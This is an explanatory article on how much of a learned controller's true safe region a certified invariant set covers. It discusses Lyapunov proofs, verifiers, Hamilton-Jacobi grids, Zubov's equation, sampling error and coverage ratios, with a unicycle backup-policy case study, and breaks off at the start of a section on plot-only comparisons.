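# How conservative certified invariant sets of learned controllers are compared with their true safe regions

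## What is a certified invariant set, and what is the true safe region?

A controller is a rule that determines what a machine's motors, valves or rudders do next, based on the machine's current condition. Control engineers call the machine the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. Engineers used to write most controllers as formulas, but many newer ones are neural networks that learn by trial and error against a reward (reinforcement learning) or by copying an expert (imitation learning). A learned rule that maps the state to a control input is called a policy.

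The true safe region of a learned policy is the set of all starting states from which the policy keeps the plant safe forever. Learned policies often do well in tests, but tests try only a finite number of starting states. A mathematical proof can show that some states belong to the safe region, and those states make up the certified set. The certified set is therefore never larger than the true safe region and is usually smaller.

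### The closed loop and its invariant sets

Once the policy is fixed, the plant and policy together form a single dynamical system, called the closed loop. In discrete time, its state follows x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), where f is the plant and π is the policy. We write g(x) as shorthand for f(x, π(x)). In continuous time, the state follows dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). Without disturbances, the starting state determines all future states.

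An invariant set is a set of states that no trajectory of the closed loop leaves once inside. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses that this property is undefined until there is a controller. For a plant on its own, a set is called control invariant if at least one admissible controller, meaning one within the actuator limits, could keep the state inside. Knowing that either kind of set exists means little without knowing its size, because trivial sets qualify. An equilibrium, a state where the closed loop stays at rest, is an invariant set with one member, and *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) counts even the empty set as control invariant.

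Meeting the constraints now is much weaker than being safe. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, uses the example of a cart with position p and velocity v that must not hit a wall at p = 0, and whose acceleration cannot exceed u_max. A cart moving towards the wall needs a distance of v²/(2·u_max) to stop, so it is safe only if p is at least that large. If u_max = 1, every state in the rectangle with p between 0 and 2 and v between −2 and 0 satisfies p ≥ 0, but no controller can prevent a crash from one third of the rectangle's area. Kim adds that a million successful trials do not establish invariance, since the next one may fail.

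### Lyapunov functions

Many papers prove not only safety but also that the state returns to a target equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which it does. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along trajectories. In discrete time, decreasing means that V(g(x)) < V(x). In continuous time, it means that the rate of change of V along the trajectory, ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)), is negative. A sublevel set of V is the set of states at which V is at or below a chosen level c.

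Usually nobody can prove that V decreases everywhere, so a verifier, a program that proves inequalities over whole regions, checks the decrease inside a box around the equilibrium. This alone does not make the box invariant, because a trajectory can leave the box while V is still decreasing, and nothing is guaranteed outside it. The certified set is therefore limited to the points where V is below a chosen level, with the level low enough that the whole set lies inside the box.

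Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, set the argument out for discrete time. Let X be the verified box. Let a larger box contain every state that one step from X can reach, and call the part of it outside X the ring. Let c* be the smallest value of V on the ring, choose a level c below c*, and let S be the states in X with V ≤ c. Then S is invariant:

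1. Take any state x in S other than the equilibrium, which stays where it is. Since x lies in the verified box, V(g(x)) < V(x) ≤ c < c*.
2. One step from X cannot get past the larger box, so the next state g(x) lies either in X or in the ring.
3. Everywhere on the ring V is at least c*, and V(g(x)) is less than c*. So g(x) is in X.
4. It is in X and has V ≤ c, which makes it a member of S. The same reasoning applies to the step after that, and so on without end.

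Trajectories in S converge to the equilibrium if V and g are continuous. Suppose V stayed at or above some positive number along such a trajectory. Then V would drop by at least some fixed amount ζ at every step and become negative after about V(x(0))/ζ steps, which is impossible. So V tends to zero, and the state tends to the equilibrium. S is restricted to X because V might also fall below c outside X, where the conditions have not been checked.

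Published proofs exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, because the decrease in the Lyapunov function shrinks towards zero there and numerical error can be larger than it. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023), whose ring argument Ledesma Martin and Pauli build on, proves that trajectories reach this neighbourhood in finite time and then stay close by. In its pendulum example, the neighbourhood takes up less than 0.007% of the verified box. Excluding it hardly affects the size of the set, but the theorem no longer guarantees convergence to the exact equilibrium.

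The ring is there because a discrete-time state can jump over the boundary of the box without landing on it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that a level taken from the boundary alone therefore does not guarantee invariance. Their condition does not need the ring. It requires that at every state in the box, either V is at or above the level, or V decreases and the next state is also in the box. The certified set is then the intersection of the box and the sublevel set, and it can reach the boundary of the box.

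Because continuous trajectories cannot jump, it is enough that the velocity does not point outwards wherever the sublevel set touches a wall, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) do not use V in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They rely on Nagumo's theorem, a classical result which implies that a box is invariant if the velocity never points out of it on any face. This kind of check shows that the state stays in the box, but does not necessarily show that it settles down.

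### How a program proves an inequality over a region

All these arguments rest on inequalities that must hold at infinitely many states. Three families of verifier do most of the work.

- **Satisfiability solvers**, such as dReal, take the negation of the inequality and search the region for a state that satisfies it. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the inequality holds throughout.
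- **Mixed-integer programs** suit networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. A yes-or-no variable records which of the two each unit does, linear bounds stand in for the plant's nonlinear equations on each small cell of the box, and an optimiser computes the largest possible value of V(g(x)) − V(x). A negative answer on every cell is a proof.
- **Bound propagation with branch-and-bound** pushes simple linear bounds through the network and the plant equations to get a guaranteed worst case over a box. If that is not good enough, the program splits the box and tries again on the pieces, where the bounds are tighter; the verifier α,β-CROWN handles tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

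A run can also end without an answer, because time ran out or the bounds stayed too loose. The inequality is then neither proved nor disproved, and the set may still be invariant.

### Three regions that papers call "true"

A certified set is an inner approximation of something larger. Papers differ, often silently, over what the larger thing is.

The true safe region is the set of all starting states from which the given policy keeps the plant within its constraints forever. It is invariant because if a trajectory never breaks a constraint, every later state on it is also a safe starting state. It also contains every other invariant set that lies within the constraints.

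The region of attraction is the set of states from which the controller converges. Its definition ignores constraints, so a trajectory may pass through forbidden states and still converge. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Serry, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies the states from which the closed loop converges without ever breaking a constraint. It describes this set exactly, as the states from which a running cost added up along the trajectory stays finite. The total is infinite if the trajectory touches a forbidden state or fails to converge. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) draws on Zubov's theorem, an older description of the same kind, for the region of attraction without constraints.

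The maximal control invariant set contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe. It depends on the plant, the constraints and the actuator limits, but not on any policy. It is also called the viability kernel and, in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the maximal safe set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses a related but different set, which contains the states from which one fixed backup policy can reach a small certified set within a time limit without breaking a constraint. This set is also control invariant, but it grows with the time limit and the quality of the backup policy. Simple hand-designed backup policies typically recover only a small part of the maximal set.

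The true safe region lies inside the maximal control invariant set whenever the policy respects the actuator limits and both definitions use the same plant and constraints. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) states the corresponding containment for any safe invariant set under a given control law, with disturbances included. In general, neither the true safe region nor the region of attraction contains the other. The region of attraction lies inside the true safe region only if no converging trajectory breaks a constraint, which is certain when the whole region of attraction satisfies the constraints. The reverse containment requires every trajectory that stays within the constraints to converge, so a second equilibrium or a steady oscillation within the constraints rules it out.

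A Lyapunov proof on a box within the constraints yields a set that lies inside all three regions. If the box reaches beyond the constraints, the proof guarantees only that the set lies inside the region of attraction.

### A running example

In this constructed example, the state is a single number x, the plant is dx/dt = x + u, and the input u must stay between −1 and 1. With no input, x moves away from zero. The policy opposes this motion with an input proportional to x, u = −kx, clipped to the allowed range.

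For every k above 1, the region of attraction is exactly the open interval from −1 to 1. By symmetry it is enough to look at positive x:

- Up to x = 1/k the input is not clipped, so dx/dt = −(k − 1)x. This is negative, and x decays to zero.
- Between 1/k and 1 the input sits at −1, so dx/dt = x − 1. This is still negative. The distance 1 − x grows like e^t, so x falls to 1/k in finite time and then decays as before.
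- At x = 1 the plant's push and the full input cancel, and the state stays put for ever.
- Above 1 even the full input loses. The excess x − 1 grows like e^t.

The answer doesn't depend on k, although k may still affect how hard the proof is. The example is a simplified case of a result that Aoustin and Formal'skii (2010) use in *Ball on a Beam* to balance a ball on a motor-driven beam. In their rig, the corresponding limit for a ball at rest on a level beam is 6.8 cm from the pivot, where the motor's full torque just balances the ball's weight. Their linearised model has one unstable mode, so clipped linear feedback converges from every state that any admissible input could bring back. With two unstable modes, as on their circular beam, this feedback can recover a set of states arbitrarily close to that full set, but not all of it.

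Changing k and the constraint pulls the three regions apart:

| Gain k | Constraint | This controller stays safe | This controller converges | Some controller could stay safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | −1 to 1, ends included | −1 to 1, ends excluded | −1 to 1, ends included |
| 2 | −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1, ends excluded | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1 | −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | −1 to 1, ends included | only x = 0 | −1 to 1, ends included |
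| 0.5 | −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | only x = 0 | only x = 0 | −1 to 1, ends included |

With k = 1, the input exactly cancels the plant's push, so every state from −1 to 1 stays where it is and remains safe forever, but does not converge. With k = 0.5, the policy is too weak to keep any state safe, although a better policy could keep the whole interval safe.

### Conservatism

The coverage ratio is the volume of the certified set divided by the volume of a named reference region (length in one dimension, area in two), and conservatism is one minus that ratio. For example, if k = 2, V = x², and a verifier has checked the decrease in V only for x between −0.8 and 0.8, the certified set is that interval. It covers 80% of the region of attraction. The missing 20% comes entirely from the choice of interval to check, since V also decreases for |x| between 0.8 and 1.

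When the volumes are finite and nonzero, coverage of the maximal control invariant set equals the certified share of the policy's true safe region multiplied by the share of the maximal set that this region fills. Low coverage may therefore come from a weak proof or a weak policy. In the last row of the table, it comes from the policy, whose true safe region is a single point while the maximal set has length 2, so even a perfect proof would give zero coverage.

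The choice of reference set can change a score completely. Yang and colleagues give a two-dimensional closed loop that multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, with V the squared distance from the origin and a square box of side 2. The largest sublevel set of V inside the box is a disc that covers about 79% of it, although the whole box is invariant. The closed loop converges to the origin from every state in the plane, so the disc, the box and any other bounded set all score zero against its region of attraction.

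## How is the gap between the two measured?

A coverage ratio compares the volume of the certified set with that of the true safe region or the region of attraction. The certified set is easier to measure because the proof comes with a test, such as V(x) ≤ c, that a computer can apply to any state. The other two regions rarely have such a test, so researchers have to estimate them. Overestimating either region makes the certificate look more conservative than it is, and underestimating has the opposite effect.

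### Simulating sampled starting states

The most direct method is simulation. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) describes it for the region of attraction. An analyst draws N starting states at random from a chosen box, simulates each one until it is clear where the trajectory ends up, and counts the number M that converge to the equilibrium. The region then fills about M/N of the box. For the true safe region, the analyst instead counts the trajectories that never break a constraint.

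Stopping each simulation at a finite time T makes the estimated safe region too large, because a trajectory that would break a constraint after T counts as safe. It usually makes the estimated region of attraction too small, because a trajectory still on its way to the equilibrium at T counts as a failure.

The running example shows both effects. With k = 2 and the constraint −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, the true safe region and the region of attraction are both the interval from −1 to 1, apart from the endpoints.

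- **Counting safe trajectories.** Above x = 1 the excess x − 1 grows like e^t, so a start just above 1 takes a while to reach the limit at 2. With T = 3, every start up to 1 + e^(−3), or about 1.05, looks safe.
- **Counting converged trajectories.** Suppose "converged" means within 0.1 of zero. A start at a small distance d below 1 gets there after a time ln(2.5/d). With T = 3, only starts up to about 0.88 count.

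A certified interval from −0.8 to 0.8 covers 80% of either region, but the first count gives a coverage of 76% and the second gives 91%. A longer simulation would reduce these errors, but more samples would not. At T = 10, both errors are about 0.01% or less.

Published studies also have to choose a simulation time T. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) stops its simulations at t = 100 and counts both kinds of trajectory, with 200 simulations for each of 5,000 network nodes. In *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017), the finite-time estimate approaches the long-run value of about 0.987 only beyond a certain time scale.

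Numerical error also matters. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, warn that a large time step can make converging trajectories appear not to converge. Near a region's boundary, rounding alone can push a simulated trajectory to the wrong side. Schultz and colleagues tested this effect by varying the arithmetic precision. For a driven pendulum whose regions of attraction have fractal boundaries, some starting points changed destination, but each region's estimated share of 1,000 starting points mostly stayed within one standard error. For a map whose regions are so finely mixed that each has pieces of the others arbitrarily close by, the estimates moved by up to 50%. They suggest repeating the simulation at lower precision and checking that the result changes by less than the sampling error.

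### Solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid

Simulation follows one trajectory at a time, while the Hamilton-Jacobi method computes a value for every point on a grid of states at once. Each state has a margin, a number that is zero or positive where the constraints hold and negative where they do not. The value of a state is the smallest margin the trajectory from it ever reaches when the inputs are chosen to keep that minimum as large as possible. States with a value of zero or more are safe.

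The program starts with the margin as the value at every grid point. It then repeatedly replaces each value with the smaller of the margin at that point and the best value that any admissible input can reach a short time later. Values can only fall, so if the program stops before they settle, the set still contains states that fail later and is too large. Interpolating between grid points adds an error that can make the set too large or too small. If a set is 128 cells wide and each edge is off by one cell, its area is off by about 3%.

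Since the update picks the best admissible input, the result approximates the maximal control invariant set. Computing the true safe region of one policy requires using that policy's input in the update instead. Yun and colleagues use the maximal set as their reference for a three-dimensional vehicle model, on a grid of 256 by 241 points at a single speed. They call it a numerical approximation and give no error bound. Any shortfall they measure therefore reflects the backup policy and its time limit as well as grid error.

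The computation required limits the method to a few dimensions. That one slice has about 62,000 grid points, but a full six-dimensional grid with 250 points per axis would have 2.4 × 10^14. Yun and colleagues consider the method impractical for their ten-dimensional quadrotor.

### Zubov's equation

For the region of attraction, Zubov's theorem gives an exact description. It looks for a function W that is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, tends to 1 at the region's boundary, and satisfies

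∇W(x)·f(x, π(x)) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is a function that is positive away from the equilibrium. The region of attraction is then exactly the set where W < 1. An ordinary Lyapunov function only has to decrease, so its sublevel sets may stop far short of the boundary. Zubov's equation also fixes how fast W decreases, and the factor 1 − W makes that rate fade to zero as W approaches 1.

W can be constructed by integrating a power of the state's norm along the trajectory. Li and colleagues use W(x) = tanh(a∫‖x(t)‖^p dt), where a and p are positive constants and the integral runs over all future time. W is below 1 if the trajectory converges quickly enough for the integral to be finite, and equals 1 if the trajectory does not converge, because the integral is then infinite.

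In the running example, W = x² is a solution, with Ψ equal to 2x²/(1 − x²) for |x| up to 1/2 and 2|x|/(1 + |x|) for larger |x|. At x = 0.8, W falls at a rate of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which equals Ψ(1 − W). The condition x² < 1 again gives the interval from −1 to 1.

For constrained systems, Serry and colleagues use a running cost that leads to a discrete-time version of the equation, 1 − W(x) = e^(−q(x))(1 − W(g(x))), where q(x) is the cost of one step and g(x) is the next state.

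Zubov's equation has a closed-form solution for few systems. Kang, Sun and Xu (2021), in *Data-Driven Computational Methods for the Domain of Attraction and Zubov's Equation*, compute the solution in low dimensions by integrating the state and its accumulated cost together, and in high dimensions by training a neural network. They apply the network to a ten-generator model of the New England power system.

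A trained network only approximates W, and its error can make the estimated region too large or too small. If someone can prove that the error is at most e everywhere, then every state where the network's output is below 1 − e belongs to the region of attraction, and any state in the region that this test misses has W of at least 1 − 2e. In the running example, an error bound of 0.05 would still give an interval reaching to about 0.95. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) derives an error estimate for approximate solutions of this kind. Serry and colleagues stress that a trained network alone is not a certificate, and they run a verifier afterwards.

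### Bounds from inside and outside

The most reliable reference is a pair of sets, one guaranteed to lie inside the true region and one guaranteed to contain it. For plants with polynomial equations, optimisation can produce both. It searches for polynomials, up to a chosen degree, that equal a sum of squares and are therefore never negative. *Convex computation of the region of attraction of polynomial control systems* (2012) constructs sets that contain the region of attraction, and *Inner approximations of the region of attraction for polynomial dynamical systems* (Korda, Henrion and Jones, 2012) constructs sets that lie inside it. Both converge to the region as the degree rises.

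Inner and outer bounds on the true safe region limit the coverage ratio. If a certified set has volume 4, the inner bound has volume 5 and the outer bound has volume 6.25, the certified set covers between 64% and 80% of the true region.

The two bounds must apply to the same region. The 2012 methods bound regions defined over a finite time, while an invariance proof covers all future time. *Inner approximations of the maximal positively invariant set for polynomial dynamical systems* (2019) removes the time limit for the largest invariant set within the constraints, which for a closed loop is the true safe region. *Converse Lyapunov Functions and Converging Inner Approximations to Maximal Regions of Attraction* (2021) removes it for the region of attraction. A neural policy is usually not a polynomial, so anyone applying these methods to one must first approximate it with a polynomial and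 then account for the error.

Another inner bound, which does not need polynomials, starts with a certified set and repeatedly adds every state from which the closed loop moves into the set without breaking a constraint. Serry and colleagues note that these sets converge to the exact region from inside. In the running example, the states that reach the interval from −0.8 to 0.8 within one time unit extend to 0.93, and those that reach it within three time units extend to 0.99. But the description of the set becomes more complicated with every round and soon becomes impractical for a verifier.

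### Computing a volume by counting points

Researchers can test exactly whether a point lies in the certified set, but the set often has an awkward shape, so they usually estimate its volume by Monte Carlo integration. They draw N random points from a box, find the fraction p that pass the test, and multiply p by the volume of the box. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) use a million points and average over ten trials in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*.

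The standard error of the share p, estimated from N samples, is √(p(1 − p)/N). Relative to p, it is √((1 − p)/(pN)). With a million samples and a set that fills 0.5% of the box, about 5,000 points land inside, with a standard error of about 71 points, or 1.4%. The number of dimensions affects the relative error only indirectly, because a set in many dimensions often fills a tiny share of its box, and the relative error grows as that share shrinks. Li and colleagues report that the region they found for a cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, fills less than 1% of a four-dimensional box.

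A coverage ratio can use the same sample points to estimate both volumes. If 10,000 points land in the true region and half of them also land in the certified set, the estimated coverage is 50%, with a standard error of half a percentage point. The finite simulation time caused much larger errors in the running example, of 4 and 11 percentage points.

Small sets are harder to measure by sampling. The proofs of Li and colleagues exclude a small hole around the equilibrium, and they report its volume as 0 for their six-dimensional plants because none of 50 million sampled points landed in it. This only implies that the hole probably fills less than about 6 parts in 100 million of the sampled box. If they sampled the final training box listed for their quadrotor, which has a volume of about 4.2 billion, the hole could have a volume of about 250. That would be larger than the whole region of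 103 to 114 that Long and colleagues certify for a quadrotor with the same physical parameters, but negligible next to the region of several million that Li and colleagues found.

### What zero failures prove

The limit of 6 parts in 100 million comes from a general rule. If a share q of the states in a set fail, the chance that N independent samples all miss them is (1 − q)^N, which is roughly e^(−qN). That chance drops below 5% once qN exceeds 3. Zero failures in N trajectories therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the failing share is below about 3/N.

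The usual standard error is misleading here because it is exactly zero when every trajectory succeeds. For this reason, *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* uses the Agresti–Coull method instead. Even if all 200 of its trajectories for a node succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

Li and colleagues sampled more than a million trajectories from their estimated region for a twelve-dimensional quadrotor, and all converged. The share of the region from which trajectories fail to converge is therefore probably below 3 in a million. They estimate the region's volume at about 1.2 billion, so that share could still amount to a volume of about 3,500. A search that followed the gradient of the Lyapunov condition often found states that violate it. The attempted proof fails because of these states, although trajectories from them may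 still converge.

Invariance must hold for every state in the set, so no finite number N of sampled states can establish it. The 3/N limit also applies only to states drawn in the same way as the samples, and a plant may spend much of its time in a part of the set that random sampling rarely hits. Each simulation also stops at some time T, so it doesn't show whether the tested state stays safe after that.

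When Li and colleagues trained cartpole controllers with only the first stage of their method, every run passed the trajectory test, but none passed the gradient search or the formal proof.

### How dimension distorts volume ratios

Halving the radius of a set in n dimensions divides its volume by 2^n. The smaller set has 1/4 of the volume in two dimensions, 1/64 in six and 1/4,096 in twelve. A certified set that covers 1.6% of the true safe region's volume in six dimensions may therefore extend halfway to the region's boundary in every direction.

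Taking the nth root of the volume ratio, where n is the plant's dimension, gives the average ratio of widths and makes plants of different dimension easier to compare. Li and colleagues report regions with about 330 times the volume of the previous best for the four-dimensional cartpole, and about 380 times for a six-dimensional aircraft model. These volume ratios are similar, but the regions are about 4.3 times wider for the cartpole and 2.7 times wider for the aircraft. Their largest volume ratio, about 150,000 for the six-dimensional quadrotor, means a region about 7.3 times wider.

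Coverage measured on a two-dimensional slice can overstate coverage of the whole state space. For example, if the true region is a six-dimensional ball and the certified set is a ball with the same centre and half the radius, the certified set covers 25% of the true region on a slice through the centre but only 1.6% of it by volume.

### Choosing the denominator

Papers report the size of a certified set in at least four ways.

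- **Absolute area or volume.** Long and colleagues certify an area of 42.87 for an inverted pendulum with the standard one-step Lyapunov condition. The number depends on the units, and would be about 3,300 times larger with degrees in place of radians.
- **Share of the state box.** Their box has an area of 576, so the same set fills 7.4% of it. A box twice as wide in both directions would reduce this to 1.9%, with no change to the controller or the proof. Yun and colleagues similarly report the share of a chosen design region from which a backup policy recovers.
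- **Multiple of a baseline.** The factors of 330 and 150,000 are of this kind. They depend on how small the earlier set was.
- **Share of the true region.** This is the coverage ratio, and of the four only this one measures conservatism.

Two invented cases show why the first three measures are not enough. In both, a verifier certifies an area of 2 in a box of area 10, and an earlier method certified an area of 1.

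| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the true region | 2.1 | 8 |
| Certified area | 2 | 2 |
| Share of the box | 20% | 20% |
| Multiple of the baseline | 2 | 2 |
| Share of the true region | 95% | 25% |

The first three measures are identical in both cases, even though the proof in case A covers nearly as much of the safe region as possible and the proof in case B misses three quarters of it.

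Some papers compare their result with the true region, but only by eye. In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) plot their result for a van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system, over a diagram of its trajectories. They conclude that the trained estimate "closely approximates the true RoA" but give no ratio. The verified set, which lies inside that estimate, is a union of small squares, so its area is the number of squares times the area of one. A simulation on the same grid would have estimated the true region's area, which is the denominator of the ratio.

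### Comparing two controllers

Comparing the certified sets of two controllers adds another complication, because each controller has its own true region. The ratio of the certified volumes is the ratio of the true volumes multiplied by the ratio of the coverages, so a better controller or a tighter proof can raise the certified ratio.

A policy with a larger certified set can also have lower coverage. In the running example, suppose policy A uses inputs only between −0.5 and 0.5, so that its region of attraction runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a verifier certifies the interval from −0.48 to 0.48. Policy B uses the full range of inputs and has a certified interval from −0.8 to 0.8. B's certified set is 1.67 times as large as A's, but its proof is more conservative, with a coverage of 80% compared with 96% for A.

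The large factors that Li and colleagues report come from comparisons of this mixed kind. They train a new controller together with its Lyapunov function in continuous time, while the baselines use other controllers and discrete time. Long and colleagues keep the plant and the network design the same but relax the Lyapunov condition, so that the function only has to decrease on average over several steps. The certified area for the pendulum roughly doubles, but they retrain the controller for each condition, so the two areas belong to different closed loops. To isolate the effect of the proof, they would have to certify one fixed controller under both conditions, or estimate the true region of each controller and compare the two coverage ratios.

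## How much of the true region do certificates cover where it can be computed?

Few studies report what fraction of the true safe region a certificate covers. Most plot a certified set beside other certified sets or over a diagram of trajectories, so readers must judge the gap by eye. Yun and colleagues give the clearest number. At one speed, their learned backup policy for a simulated vehicle recovers from 98.18% of the grid points that are safe according to a Hamilton-Jacobi computation.

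### A backup set for a unicycle

The vehicle is a unicycle model whose state is its distance from the centre of the lane, its speed and its heading. It must stay within 1.8 m of the centre and within 60° of straight ahead. It can speed up or brake at up to 5 m/s² and turn at up to 1 radian per second.

Yun and colleagues begin with a small ellipsoid of states around driving straight along the centre at 5 m/s. A Lyapunov argument proves that a linear controller keeps the state inside this base set. Outside the base set, a neural network steers the vehicle toward it. The network and the linear controller make up the backup policy. The backup set contains the states from which this policy safely reaches the base set within a time limit T.

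Reinforcement learning trains the network with a reward of β^N for a run that arrives safely after N steps, where β is slightly below 1, and zero for any other run. With β = 0.98, the reward is 0.67 for arriving safely after 20 steps and 0.30 after 60. The network therefore learns to arrive safely and quickly, which enlarges the backup set for a given time limit.

The backup set is invariant under the backup policy, however good or bad the network is:

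1. Take any state in the set. The backup policy brings it into the base set by time T and meets the constraints on the way.
2. Let a short time s pass. The vehicle is now further along the same trajectory, which still enters the base set on schedule.
3. The linear controller then keeps the vehicle in the base set, so it is still there at time s + T.
4. The state at time s therefore also reaches the base set within a time T, and so belongs to the backup set.

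A poor network gives a small but still valid set. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so only the base set needs an explicit certificate, and nobody has to run a verifier on the network.

### What the longer time limit changed

In the main driving experiments, T was one second. Yun and colleagues tested the learned backup policy on a grid of about 4.9 million states with speeds from 0 to 12 m/s. It recovered from 33% of the grid points outside the base set, compared with 23% for a purely linear backup policy. The learned policy recovered from 99% of the points from which the linear one did.

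Neither percentage is a coverage ratio, because the grid includes states from which no controller could stay in the lane, such as a fast vehicle at the edge pointing outwards. The time limit also excludes safe states. Braking from 12 to 5 m/s takes 1.4 seconds and straightening up from 60° takes just over one second, so many vehicles cannot settle within a second under any policy.

For the comparison with the Hamilton-Jacobi result, Yun and colleagues raised the time limit T to three seconds and trained a new network. They compared only this three-second version, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra time from that of retraining.

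The longer limit would also require more computation while driving, because a safety layer has to check the constraints at every step of the predicted backup trajectory, and three seconds contain three times as many steps. The 98.18% figure is therefore for a larger set than the one used to produce the driving results.

### What the 98.18% is a fraction of

The denominator is the number of grid points at 5 m/s that the Hamilton-Jacobi computation marks as safe. These points approximate a slice of the maximal control invariant set. The backup policy has an advantage on this slice because 5 m/s is also the speed at the centre of the base set. A vehicle that starts at 5 m/s has no speed error to correct, while one that starts at 12 m/s would spend almost half of the three seconds braking.

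The missing 1.82% is too small to interpret, because an error of about one grid cell along the edges could account for all of it or make a somewhat larger gap look this small.

Coverage of the backup policy's own true safe region is at least as high, apart from this grid error, because that region lies inside the maximal set. On this slice, the time limit and the shape of the base set reduce coverage very little.

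### What the theorem guarantees

The backup policy rarely drives the vehicle. A second network, the task policy, proposes an input that follows a reference path. The safety layer then picks the input closest to that proposal among the admissible inputs that keep the backup trajectory available. Yun and colleagues prove that the filtered policy never breaks a constraint or exceeds the actuator limits if the vehicle starts anywhere in the backup set. This holds for any task policy, including an untrained one.

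The guarantee assumes that the plant follows its model exactly and that the safety layer enforces its conditions along the whole backup trajectory. In practice, the program enforces them only at a finite set of times and relies on smooth enough dynamics and a fast enough control rate to cover the times in between.

The measured set also differs from the one in the theorem, which is defined by exact trajectories. The 98.18% figure comes from counting grid points whose simulated trajectories arrive. No verifier has proved that the states between those points belong to the set, so the figure is a sampled estimate of the size of a provably invariant set.

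The guarantee also applies to the filtered policy, not to the task network alone. Yun and colleagues showed this with a ten-dimensional quadrotor that must stay below a ceiling while it follows a vertical loop. All 1,000 test flights were safe with the safety layer on, but all 1,000 broke through the ceiling when the same network flew without it. Every flight started inside the backup set, yet none of those starts lay in the unfiltered network's true safe region. A certificate can therefore cover most of a maximal control invariant set even when the learned network alone is unsafe from every tested start.

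Yun and colleagues had no Hamilton-Jacobi reference for the quadrotor, so they sampled 3,584 starting states near the flight path and counted how many a backup policy could bring into its base set within two seconds. The learned policy succeeded from 84% of the states and a hand-designed one from 60%. For states close to the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. The samples probably include states that no controller could save, so the learned policy's success rate on recoverable states is at least 84% and could be as high as 100%.

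### Bounding the maximal set from both sides

A Hamilton-Jacobi grid gives one approximate boundary, while *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives proven inner and outer bounds on the true one. The neural network there is part of the plant model and no policy is fixed in advance, so the bounded sets are maximal control invariant sets.

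Their program divides the state space into small boxes and sorts them into three groups: certified, proved outside, and undecided.

- **Certified boxes.** The program starts with every box as a candidate. It keeps a box if it can find a single input that sends the whole box into the current candidate set, using an overestimate of where the box can land. If it finds none, it splits the box, and it discards boxes that still fail at the smallest allowed size. Each discarded box makes the target smaller for the others, so the program repeats the test until nothing changes. The boxes that remain form a control invariant set.
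- **Boxes proved outside.** The program starts with none. It adds a box if every admissible input sends all of it out of the constraints or into boxes already known to be outside, and repeats until nothing changes.
- **Undecided boxes.** These are the rest.

There are infinitely many possible inputs, but the program needs to test only finitely many. Ye and colleagues use linear bounds, so the edges of the overestimate move linearly as the input changes. The set of boxes that the overestimate touches changes only when an edge crosses a grid line. These crossings divide the inputs into finitely many regions, and testing one input from each is enough.

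The certified set's coverage is at least C/(C + U), where C is the total volume of the certified boxes and U is the total volume of the undecided boxes. This lower bound is proved, unlike a comparison with simulations. Ye and colleagues plot the three groups of boxes for two plants and show that the undecided band shrinks as the grid gets finer, but they don't report the volumes or the ratio.

The first plant is a car travelling at 6 m/s in a lane with 0.75 m to spare on each side. It has two state variables, and a small ReLU network approximates its equations of motion. Computing the certified set took less than four seconds on the finest grid, which had 1,024 cells along each axis. The second plant is an agent moving through a turbulent flow in a plane, with a larger network that models the flow. Computing its certified set took 80 seconds with 1,024 cells per axis and 2,056 seconds with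 4,096.

More dimensions would require more computation and make the undecided band a larger share of the volume. If a cube is 100 cells wide and its outermost layer of cells is undecided, that layer holds 4% of the area in two dimensions and 11% of the volume in six.

The proofs also apply to the network model, not to the original equations. For the car, the network's typical one-step prediction error is about 0.0007, or half the width of the smallest cell. This doesn't bound the worst-case error, so a set certified for the network isn't necessarily certified for the car model it imitates.

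The program could apply the same sorting to a learned policy by using the policy's input at each state instead of searching over inputs. The certified boxes would then lie inside the policy's true safe region, and the certified and undecided boxes together would contain it.

### Comparisons that exist only as plots

Samanipour and Poonawala (2025), in *SEROAISE*, compare their sets only with earlier certified sets. Their method applies to piecewise-affine systems, which follow a different linear rule (plus a constant) in each cell of the state space. ReLU networks have this form, so to handle an ordinary closed loop, they first fit a small ReLU network to its dynamics.

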